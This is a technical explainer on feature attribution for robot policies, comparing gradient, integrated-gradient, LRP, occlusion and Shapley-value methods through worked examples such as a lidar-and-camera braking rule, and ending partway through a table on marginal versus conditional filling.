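# Feature attribution for robot policies: which sensors drive the actions, and how reliable the rankings are

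## What a robot policy reads, and four meanings of "this sensor matters"

Feature attribution methods score each input of a trained model by how much it drives the output. Researchers developed many of these methods for models that classify images or text. In robotics, the model is a policy, a learned function that maps what a robot senses to the action it takes. The inputs are camera images, joint angles, force or distance readings and sometimes a written instruction, and the output is a set of motor commands. Engineers tend to read the scores as a ranking of the robot's sensors by importance.

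The meaning of "important" in such a ranking depends on the method. This is easy to miss because the rankings look alike. Telling them apart requires some idea of a policy's inputs and outputs.

### A walking robot and a robot arm

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, trained policies for a simulated A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a small dog. At each time step the policy receives 64 numbers. They fall into nine sensor channels, a channel being one input, or one group of inputs, from a single source:

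- the position of the robot's body
- the direction of gravity relative to the body
- the body's angular velocity
- the body's linear velocity
- joint positions
- joint velocities
- joint torques
- foot positions
- the contact of each foot with the ground

From these numbers the policy computes a desired position for each joint.

Several of the nine channels share the same hardware. On a real robot, encoders in the motors measure joint positions and velocities, and foot positions are calculated from the joint positions and the leg geometry. An inertial measurement unit supplies the angular velocity and the direction of gravity, and an estimator combines its accelerations with the leg geometry to get the linear velocity. A low score for foot position would therefore not justify removing any hardware, since the joint readings still need the encoders. A low score for foot contact might, because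 that channel has its own force sensor at the end of each leg. For trotting and bounding, the policy also receives a two-number clock signal that encodes the phase of the gait. No sensor measures this signal, and Yu and colleagues leave it out of their sensor ranking.

These policies were trained with deep reinforcement learning. The policy is a neural network that acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the sum of future rewards, called the return. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) writes the return as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The reward scores only the results of the policy's actions, and nobody labels the right action at each step.

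The arm policy in *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026), which performs simulated manipulation tasks, takes different inputs: images from a third-person camera and a wrist camera, a written instruction, and eight numbers of proprioception. Proprioception is the robot's sensing of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper position. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines as a vision-language model, already trained on web images and text, that developers have adapted to output robot actions.

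VLAs learn mostly by imitation. People demonstrate a task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and training pushes the policy's output towards the action the person took in the same situation. Any cue that predicts the person's action in the demonstrations lowers the training error, whether or not it was the reason for the action.

A channel can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* that almost all recent VLAs take proprioception as an input. In their experiments, it consists of 16 numbers: seven for the position and orientation of the gripper, seven for the position and orientation of the robot's mobile base, and two for the gripper's joints. But the base's position is in world coordinates, so the channel also includes the robot's location in the room. Zhao and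 colleagues therefore caution against interpreting the channel's effect as purely internal motor feedback.

A VLA for manipulation usually outputs several actions at a time. In Kadam and Parsa's notation, the model takes in the images, the instruction and the proprioceptive state at time t and outputs an action chunk, the H actions a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1), which the robot carries out before it queries the model again. Kim and Park's arm gets eight actions per query, and *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) reports up to 50 for π0, another VLA. Camera frames that arrive mid-chunk don't affect the motion under way, so an experimenter can change what the policy reads only from one query to the next. Kim and Park therefore line up the stages of a task with the query times before testing.

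A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish. The policy works in closed loop, meaning that each action changes the scene and therefore the next observation. Suppose an experimenter blanks the wrist camera for a single query. A single-step test records only how far the next actions shift. A closed-loop test lets the arm carry out those actions and follows what happens. The gripper may end up two centimetres to the left, so that the next images show the cup from another angle, and the policy either corrects the error or drifts further off. A small shift in one action can therefore end up affecting the rollout more than a large one.

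### Four questions

Someone who reports that the wrist camera matters more than the joint angles could be answering any of these:

1. Nudge: if the input changes slightly, does the action change?
2. Contribution: how much did the input add to this action, compared with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information"?
3. Task dependence: if the input goes missing during a run, does the robot still complete the task?
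4. Retraining: could a policy that never had the input learn to do the task?

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) divides methods for explaining models more coarsely, into those that define an input's importance by how sensitive the output is to it and those that define it by how well the input predicts the output. It notes that both definitions are widely used.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) separates nudge from contribution with an investment example. An investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar therefore returns about ten times as much in the second investment, so the nudge score ranks it higher. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and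 the second for $10,000, so the contribution score reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, and they differ even though the model is just a sum of two terms. Ancona and colleagues recommend nudge scores, which they call local, for finding out how to change an input to get a desired output. They think contribution scores are what people usually want from an explanation.

Measuring a sensor's contribution requires a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare the event with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition networks, the paper suggests a black image as the baseline. A joint angle has no equally natural baseline, because zero degrees is a posture like any other.

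Nudge and contribution concern the action itself, while task dependence concerns its result. Shapley values credit each input with its average marginal contribution over all orders in which one could reveal the inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier conference paper by Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, points out that Shapley values applied to a policy explain its decisions, not its performance. If the best action is the same in every state, for instance, no input should get credit for performance, since the agent could do equally well without observing any inputs. To measure performance, Kim and Park replace an input during part of a run, let the robot act on the replacement until the run ends, and score the whole run 1 for success or 0 for failure.

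The retraining question is how much predictive power a new policy would lose if it were trained without the sensor. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, distinguish the predictive power that a given model draws from an input from the power that the best possible model could draw from it. Leave-one-covariate-out, which *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) describes, is one way to estimate the second quantity. It refits the model without the input and measures the loss in predictive power. This loss can be small even for a sensor that the existing policy relies on heavily, if another channel carries the same information and a new policy would learn to use it. Covert and colleagues note that if two inputs are perfectly correlated, removing either one and refitting loses no predictive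 power, so both look unimportant even when the model needs one of them badly.

Whether to retrain a policy when studying its inputs depends on what the researchers want to learn. Beechey and colleagues want to explain how a particular agent would act with some inputs missing. They reject retraining because the retrained policy solves a different optimisation problem and may not resemble the original. Zhao and colleagues want to know how to build the next agent, so they insist on retraining. They base every claim about a design on separately trained systems, so that a difference in success reflects the design and not a disturbance to one trained model.

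A small case shows how far apart the answers can lie. In an illustration by Beechey and colleagues, a self-driving car follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right. If the car could not see the sign, it would pick a side at random. Both routes happen to be equally long. Beechey and colleagues use the junction to separate behaviour from outcomes, but it will stretch to all four questions:

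| Question | What happens at the junction | Does the sign matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Someone tilts the sign by a degree; the car still turns right | No |
| Contribution | Seeing the sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1 | Yes, by 0.5 |
| Task dependence | With the sign hidden the car may turn left, but it drives the same distance | No |
| Retraining | A car that learned without this sign could take either road and arrive just as soon | No |

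An engineer who saw only the 0.5 might put the sign on a list of things the car cannot do without.

### What people want from a ranking

The most direct use of a ranking is choosing sensors. Yu and colleagues rank channels to find a minimal set, which would make a robot lighter and cheaper and leave fewer quantities to estimate from noisy measurements. They argue that ablation, in which researchers remove one input at a time and see whether performance drops, takes many rounds of training and yields no percentages, whereas a ranking needs only one trained policy. The ranking does require less training, but its scores measure how much each channel contributes to the trained policy's actions. Whether a robot can do without a sensor depends on how well a policy performs when retrained without it, so Yu and colleagues also train new policies on the top-ranked channels alone.

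Feature attribution can also help decide what to improve. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) trains humanoid and four-legged robots to imitate reference motions, which reach the policy through two encoders, networks that compress the motion into a short code. To measure how much the trained policy relies on each encoder, the paper shuffles that encoder's output among 1,000 simulated robots at every control step. It uses the results to judge which encoder is worth improving further.

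Attribution can also help find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data but not in general. Proprioception is often suspected of providing them. It describes the same physical space as the actions, and demonstrated motion is smooth, so a policy can score well in training by continuing whatever the arm was just doing. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier warnings about policies that copy their own recent trajectory, and about policies that continue a task to "completion" based only on internal progress, even when the camera shows that it has failed. A high score for proprioception would be a reason to check for these shortcuts, but would not prove that the policy uses one, since a good policy also needs the gripper's position. Outside robotics, Covert and colleagues use importance scores to trace a model's unexpectedly poor performance to corrupted inputs.

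Attribution can also help explain a failure after it happens. Yu and colleagues mention earlier work that measured how strongly a walking robot's proprioceptive readings influenced its commanded foot height at different time steps, to analyse what happens when a foot gets trapped during a trot. An average over the whole run would be of little use here, because the problem occurs in a few moments. To show that a reading caused the fall, and not only that it shaped the preceding command, an investigator would also need evidence of task dependence.

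### The braking robot

The differences between methods are easiest to see on a rule small enough to work through by hand. A robot drives forward with two sensors trained on the path: a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a camera. Each supplies a closeness reading, where 0 means a clear path and a higher number means a nearer obstacle. The robot brakes by the larger of the two:

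braking = max(lidar, camera)

At the moment of interest, the lidar reads 1.0 and the camera reads 0.9, so the braking command is 1.0. The baseline is a clear path, with both readings at 0 and no braking. The command rises by 1.0 from the baseline, and a method that measures contribution has to divide that rise between the lidar and the camera.

The rule is a reasonable design because one sensor may miss an obstacle that the other detects, but it makes attribution awkward. The readings nearly agree, and either alone would have made the robot brake hard, yet only the larger one sets the command. Real robots have many overlaps like this. The walking robot's policy, for example, receives both joint positions and foot positions relative to the body, even though the first determine the second.

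Because the whole model is visible, the rule also avoids a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raise about real networks, where it is hard to tell whether a strange score comes from a flaw in the model or in the attribution method. They discuss the mirror-image case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Two methods that both satisfy their requirements divide the credit for that function differently, and they write that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

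## Gradient methods and the choices hidden in a score

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations. Backpropagation, also used in training, works backwards through the chain to compute how strongly the output responds to each input. Gradient methods turn these responses into attributions. They are fast because a few backward passes score every input at once, but they need access to the network's internals.

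In the formulas below, F is one motor command, xᵢ is one input number and x′ᵢ is the baseline value of that input.

### Four ways to compute a score

The plain gradient is the slope of the command with respect to one input at its current reading:

gradientᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the braking example, where the lidar reads 1.0 and the camera 0.9, a slightly higher lidar reading raises the braking by the same amount, and a slightly higher camera reading has no effect, so the gradient is 1 for the lidar and 0 for the camera. Saliency maps of images usually show the gradient's absolute value, which, as Ancona and colleagues note, hides whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output.

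Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the reading:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

If the command is a weighted sum of the inputs, this product is the term that each input adds. For any other policy, it is an extrapolation that assumes the current slope continues down to a reading of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the method therefore has a baseline of zero for every input, even though its user never chose one. The lidar scores 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 and the camera scores 0.9 × 0 = 0.

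Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the baseline explicit. The user picks a baseline, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, computes the gradient at many points on the way, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance the input has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

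Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the actual command and the command at the baseline, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, the command changes at a rate equal to the sum of the slopes, each multiplied by its input's distance from the baseline, and integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change.

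With a baseline of zero, the lidar reads α and the camera reads 0.9α at every point of the path. The lidar reading is always larger, so its gradient is 1 and the camera's is 0. The lidar scores 1.0 and the camera scores 0, which add up to the full braking command.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend checking whether the scores add up as completeness requires and taking more steps if they don't. Because completeness holds for any baseline, this check can reveal a poor approximation but not a poor baseline.

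Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't mention gradients at all. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron k then hands its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them fed in:

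R(i←k) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all the neurons that feed k. A neuron's relevance is the total it receives, and the relevance of a whole layer stays the same all the way to the inputs.

The braking rule is a small enough network to try this on. It equals camera + ReLU(lidar − camera), where a rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The output of 1.0 is the sum of 0.9 directly from the camera and 0.1 from the ReLU, so the relevance splits the same way. The ReLU's 0.1 is the sum of +1.0 from the lidar and −0.9 from the camera, so its relevance splits into those amounts. The camera's total relevance is therefore 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the lidar's is 1.0.

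All four methods thus agree, but this is weak confirmation because they all depend on the same slope. This includes LRP, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows reduces to gradient times input when every activation in the network is piecewise linear, as a ReLU is. With other activations, the two can differ greatly. A common variant called ε-LRP scales relevance by a unit's output divided by its input. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so this ratio can become huge near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful scores in networks with such units.

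Even in ReLU networks, the result depends on the treatment of biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, and at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 that output is 1. The formula above, which omits biases, gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f but 2 and −1 in g. If the biases take their own share of the relevance, both networks yield 3 and −1, the same scores as gradient times input. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and acknowledge that several algorithms satisfy them, so saying "we used LRP" doesn't fully specify how a score was computed.

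### Units and zero points

The plain gradient depends on the units of each input. An image classifier's inputs are all pixels on the same scale, but a robot's are in radians, metres, newtons and metres per second. If a motor command rises by 2.0 per radian of knee angle, it rises by only 0.035 per degree, because one radian is about 57.3 degrees. A change of units alone could therefore move the knee from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Changing units does not affect gradient times input, since at 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees, the product is 1.0 either way. Integrated gradients is also unaffected, as long as the user converts the baseline along with the reading.

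Researchers can compare plain gradients after putting all inputs on a common scale. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* for a policy that controls factory air compressors. They averaged the absolute gradient over 800 random states and compared the result with SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Air pressure ranked first under both methods in every configuration. But in a setup with three compressors and a three-step demand forecast, SHAP ranked the load of one compressor above the first forecast value, while the gradient ranked that forecast value above all the compressor loads. The gradients also depend on the scale chosen. If a knee can move through 2 radians but usually varies by 0.2, its gradient is ten times larger when the engineer divides the angle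 by the full range instead of the usual variation.

Moving an encoder's zero point has the opposite effect, changing gradient times input but not the gradient. Suppose a technician recalibrates the knee so that the same posture reads 2.0 radians instead of 0.5, and adjusts the network's biases so that every command stays the same. The gradient is still 2.0, but gradient times input rises from 1.0 to 4.0, so the knee appears four times as important even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

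Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this kind of change on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They shifted the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 and adjusted the biases to cancel the shift. The two versions had identical predictions and gradients, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all gave different maps for them. Integrated gradients with an all-black baseline gave the same map for both, because the value for black shifted with the data.

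That repair worked only because every pixel had shifted by the same amount. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead, a baseline with one value for all pixels also failed. Robots are more like the checkerboard case because each joint has its own zero point. A robot's baseline should therefore be a physical posture, such as standing still, which the engineer converts into the reading each encoder would give. Differences from the baseline then stay the same wherever the zero points lie.

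Kindermans and colleagues also constructed a shift that made a picture of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. A viewer would notice the cat, but the researchers worry about inputs such as audio, where people can't check an explanation by eye. People can't check an explanation of a list of joint readings by eye either.

### An impossible baseline

Yu and colleagues used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for all 64 inputs of their walking robot. Zero joint velocities describe a leg at rest, but no posture produces a gravity vector of (0, 0, 0), because the vector represents a direction and its length is always 1. When the robot stands upright, the vector is (0, 0, −1). On the path from the baseline to that reading, the method computes gradients at points such as (0, 0, −0.5). The policy never received such inputs in training, so training did not shape its response to them.

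A second problem is that a reading equal to its baseline always scores zero, however the policy uses it, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is zero. That level would be fatal, but with a zero baseline it gets no importance. With the same baseline, the first two components of an upright robot's gravity vector also score zero, even though they indicate that the robot isn't leaning.

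An upright baseline is better because the robot can take that posture. The straight path is still a problem because halfway between upright and lying on one side, the vector has a length of 0.71 instead of 1. A user could rotate the vector along the path instead, and completeness would still hold. But Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims, and proves new ones under different conditions. These theorems can justify the straight line, but they assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

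The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose shadows keep the braking robot's camera at about 0.5 even when nothing is in the way, and an engineer uses 0.5 for the camera and 0 for the lidar as the baseline. The camera's reading is then higher than the lidar's for the first five-sixths of the path, until both reach 0.83. The camera scores 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.33, and the lidar scores 1.0 × 1/6 = 0.17. The scores add up to 0.5, as they should, because braking rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 1.0. The camera now ranks first, although the rule and the readings haven't changed.

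*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also describes expected gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from a distribution. For a robot, these could be states recorded during normal operation. Every baseline would then be a possible state, though some points between the baseline and the reading might not be. To choose the distribution, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A normal stride would be a sensible baseline for a robot that stumbled. If a robot won't start walking, an engineer would learn little from using standing still as the baseline, because the robot is already doing that.

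### Motors at their limit

The joints of Yu and colleagues' robot can deliver at most 33.5 newton-metres. Suppose a controller requests 40 and the software clips the request to 33.5. A small change in any sensor reading might move the request to 39.9 or 40.1, but the motor still gets 33.5. The plain gradient and gradient times input are then zero for every sensor, even though the motor is at its torque limit. These zeros correctly describe the effect of a small change in a reading, but they are useless as a measure of contribution because they don't show what led the controller to request so much torque.

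Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline to the input, including the part where the command was still rising. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0. Along the path from a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the function's total rise.

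Shrikumar and colleagues describe a version with two inputs, either of which can push the output to its maximum on its own. When both are on, both gradients are zero, and switching off either input alone doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input half the credit because, unlike the braking rule, this function has a range over which both inputs raise the output.

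A realistic baseline matters more with integrated gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines an image classifier whose output rises early on the path from the baseline to the actual input and then flattens, so most of each score comes from inputs close to the baseline. If a robot's command flattens in the same way and the baseline is physically impossible, most of the score comes from the least realistic inputs.

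An engineer can also avoid the flat region by explaining the requested torque of 40 instead of the clipped command. The gradients are then nonzero, but they explain a torque the motor never delivered.

### From thousands of scores to one ranking

A policy with 64 inputs and 12 motors has 768 scores at every time step. To rank nine channels, someone has to combine these scores over motors, over time and over the inputs within each channel.

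When a robot leans, its tilt reading might raise the command to the left hip by 0.3 and lower the command to the right hip by 0.3. Adding the two scores gives 0, while adding their absolute values gives 0.6. Yu and colleagues take absolute values before adding. Bezold and colleagues compute SHAP values for the sum of all the policy's outputs, so an input that shifts work from one compressor to another can look irrelevant. Absolute values avoid this cancellation, but the scores then no longer add up to the change in the command. The motors' scales also matter, because a gripper command in millimetres will outweigh a joint command in radians unless the engineer rescales them.

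An input's scores over time are usually combined by averaging their absolute values. All ten machine learning developers interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) used rankings of this kind, and some said that the mean overlooks inputs that rarely matter but matter a lot when they do. Foot contact could be such an input. If it scores 0.02 on 99 time steps and 1.0 on the one where the robot stumbles, its mean is about 0.03, which ranks it below a joint velocity that scores a steady 0.05. Okeson and colleagues suggest also looking at the range between an input's highest and lowest score, which is 0.98 for the foot contact and 0 for the joint velocity.

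The last step, from single numbers to channels, can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose that twelve joint readings score 0.05 each and three gravity readings score 0.10 each:

| Channel | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions (12 readings) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gravity direction (3 readings) | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Summing ranks the joints first, and averaging ranks gravity first. Yu and colleagues subtract the mean of all scores, set any negative results to zero, and then average. The first two steps also favour channels with a few high scores. In this example the mean is 0.06, so each gravity reading's score falls to 0.04 and the joints' scores fall to zero, which would put the joints last even in a sum.

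The gap is far wider with cameras. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the arm policy that Kim and Park tested reads eight numbers of proprioception. If each pixel value scores 0.0001 and each proprioceptive number scores 0.1, the camera's total is about 15, compared with 0.8 for proprioception, but its average is a thousand times smaller.

### Which choices have a right answer

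For ranking whole channels by contribution, summing the signed scores within each channel works better than averaging them. Suppose a programmer replaces a channel's single joint reading with two copies, each with half the original weight. The robot behaves the same, and integrated gradients gives each copy half the original score. The channel's sum is unchanged, but its average falls by half. An average measures importance per number, and how many numbers a channel contains is often the programmer's choice. For example, the same body orientation can be written as two angles or as a three-part gravity vector. Absolute values should come after the sum, since taking them earlier counts effects that cancel out within the channel.

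Several other choices have a right answer once the question is clear. A contribution score shouldn't change with units or encoder zero points, which rules out the plain gradient and any baseline that isn't tied to a physical state. The score also shouldn't drop to zero just because a motor has reached its limit. There are enough integration steps when the scores add up to the change in the command.

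The rest are conventions, and a reader can't interpret the ranking without knowing them:

- which of the possible physical states served as the baseline
- whether the scores explain the requested command or the one after clipping
- how the engineer scaled and combined the motors
- which time steps or states entered the summary, and whether it was a mean, a range or a maximum
- for plain gradients, what scale the inputs were on
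- for LRP, which rule the researchers used and whether biases took a share

Publishing the ranking under two or three reasonable conventions would show which positions depend on the choice of convention. Okeson and colleagues tried something similar with seven developers, who first saw the usual ranking and then rankings by four summary statistics. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, because they noticed more of its intricacies. They also worried about how long the comparison would take.

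## Removal methods and Shapley values

Removal methods require only the ability to run the policy, whereas gradient methods require access to its internals. An experimenter removes an input, computes the action again and records how much the action changes. The same procedure works on a neural network, a hand-written controller or a policy that a company offers only through an online interface.

### Removing one input at a time

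Occlusion replaces part of the input with a baseline value and scores that part by the change in the output. On a camera image the part is often a square patch, and covering one patch after another produces a saliency map. For a list of sensor channels, the usual name is leave-one-out:

scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x with input i at its baseline)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies occlusion as one of the perturbation methods, whose scores depend on which altered inputs the experimenter tries. A black patch, unlike a blurred one, can look like a dark object, so the two may give different scores for the same part of the image.

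Occlusion makes a large change to the input, so it can detect an influence that the gradient misses. The controller in the earlier example requests 40 newton-metres from a motor limited to 33.5. If removing a reading lowers the request to 30, the reading scores 3.5, although its gradient is zero. But if removing it lowers the request only to 35, the motor stays at its limit and the reading scores zero.

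Redundant sensors cause the same problem. In the braking example, where the robot brakes by the larger of its two readings, removing the lidar lowers the braking from 1.0 to 0.9 and removing the camera changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives the lidar a score of 0.1 and the camera 0. The scores add up to only 0.1, although the braking rose by 1.0 from the baseline, because either sensor alone still produces braking of at least 0.9.

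The opposite experiment starts from the baseline and adds one sensor at a time. The lidar alone produces braking of 1.0 and the camera alone 0.9. Their sum of 1.9 counts most of the braking twice.

### Averaging over every order

Leave-one-out measures what a sensor contributes when it is added last, and the opposite experiment measures what it contributes when it is added first. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, averages a sensor's contribution over all possible orders. With two sensors there are two orders. The lidar adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.55. The camera adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.45. The scores now add up to 1.0. Either sensor could have supplied the first 0.9 of the braking, so the Shapley value splits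 that credit equally between them and assigns the last 0.1 to the lidar.

For n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, called a coalition, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value function v(S) is the command the policy gives when it has only the inputs in S. The factorial factor is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

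Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the command with all inputs minus the command with none.
- Linearity: if a command is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Nullity: an input that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the total equally among all the inputs satisfies those three conditions but gives a share to inputs that add nothing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the Shapley value formula from a different set of conditions. One of them is consistency, which requires that if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every coalition, that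 input's score does not fall.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the effect of the averaging with a parliament of 100 seats, where parties A and B have 49 each and party C has 2. A vote needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it. If all three vote in favour, leave-one-out gives each party zero, because the vote would have passed without that party. Each party's Shapley value is one third, although C has only two seats.

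The axioms don't specify the baseline. To explain why the robot braked at 1.0 and not at 0.9, one could set both sensors to 0.9 as the baseline. The lidar then adds 0.1 whichever sensor is added first, and the camera adds nothing.

| Method | Baseline (lidar, camera) | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
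| Shapley value | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0 |

With the zero baseline, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both divide the full 1.0, but differently. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain that both average over paths from the baseline to the actual input. Integrated gradients uses one path, on which both readings rise together and the lidar reading is always higher. The Shapley value uses paths on which one reading rises all the way before the other starts, and the camera reading rises first on half of them.

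Shapley values also depend on what counts as one input. If the robot had a second camera that also read 0.9, three sensors would share the first 0.9 of the braking. Each camera would score 0.3 and the lidar would drop from 0.55 to 0.4, although the robot would brake exactly as before. Treating the two cameras as one input restores the lidar's score to 0.55 and gives the cameras 0.45 together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* suggests scoring groups of inputs in domains with thousands of them, including robotics. Grouping also saves computation, because the 64 readings of Yu and colleagues' walking robot form about 18 billion billion coalitions, while its nine channels form 512.

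### KernelSHAP, step by step

When there are too many coalitions to try them all, KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced as part of SHAP, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them. It explains one output number of one decision, such as the command to an elbow motor, and needs background data, such as states recorded on earlier runs.

1. The program draws a sample of coalitions. The inputs in a coalition keep their actual readings and the rest count as absent.
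2. For each coalition, it fills the absent inputs with the readings from a background state and runs the policy. It repeats this with other background states and averages the commands. The average is v(S).
3. It gives each coalition the weight (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ], where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
4. It fits a linear model, v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the inputs in S, by minimising the weighted squared error. The fitted φᵢ are the estimated Shapley values.

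The weights are highest for coalitions with almost no inputs or almost all of them. With nine channels, a coalition of one or eight has a weight of 0.11, and a coalition of four or five has 0.003. This weighting makes the fit return Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings lead to other known ways of summarising a game.

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The linear model must therefore be exact in both cases, which means that φ₀ must equal the average command over the background data, and φ₀ plus all the scores must equal the actual command. Lundberg and Lee enforce these constraints by eliminating two of the unknowns. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), a large constant such as a million can also replace the infinite weights.

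The braking rule is small enough to fit by hand. If the background is a single state with both readings at 0, then φ₀ is 0, the two scores must add up to 1.0, and the two single-sensor coalitions have equal weight. The fit minimizes the squared error between the scores and their targets, which are 1.0 for the lidar and 0.9 for the camera. The targets exceed the required total by 0.9, so the best fit subtracts 0.45 from each. This gives 0.55 for the lidar and 0.45 for the camera, as before.

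Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the scores together takes fewer runs of the model than estimating each one separately. With more coalitions, the estimates approach the exact Shapley values for the v(S) from step 2, but adding coalitions can't correct an unsuitable way of filling in the absent inputs.

### What to put in place of an absent reading

In step 2, the program takes the absent readings from the background data without regard to the readings that are present. This is marginal filling. Conditional filling uses only states that match the present readings:

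- marginal: v(S) = E[ F(x_S, X_absent) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ F(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here E is an average over the background states, x_S is the actual readings of the inputs in S, and capital letters stand for readings that vary from state to state. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two agree only when the inputs are independent, and sensors on the same robot rarely are.

In a simpler example, the robot still has both a camera and a lidar, but its policy sets the braking equal to the lidar reading and does not use the camera. The two sensors always give the same reading, which is now 1.0 and averages 0.5 over the background data.

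| | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Braking with neither reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Braking with the lidar reading only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Braking with the camera reading only | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Braking with both readings | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of the lidar | 0.5 | 0.25 |
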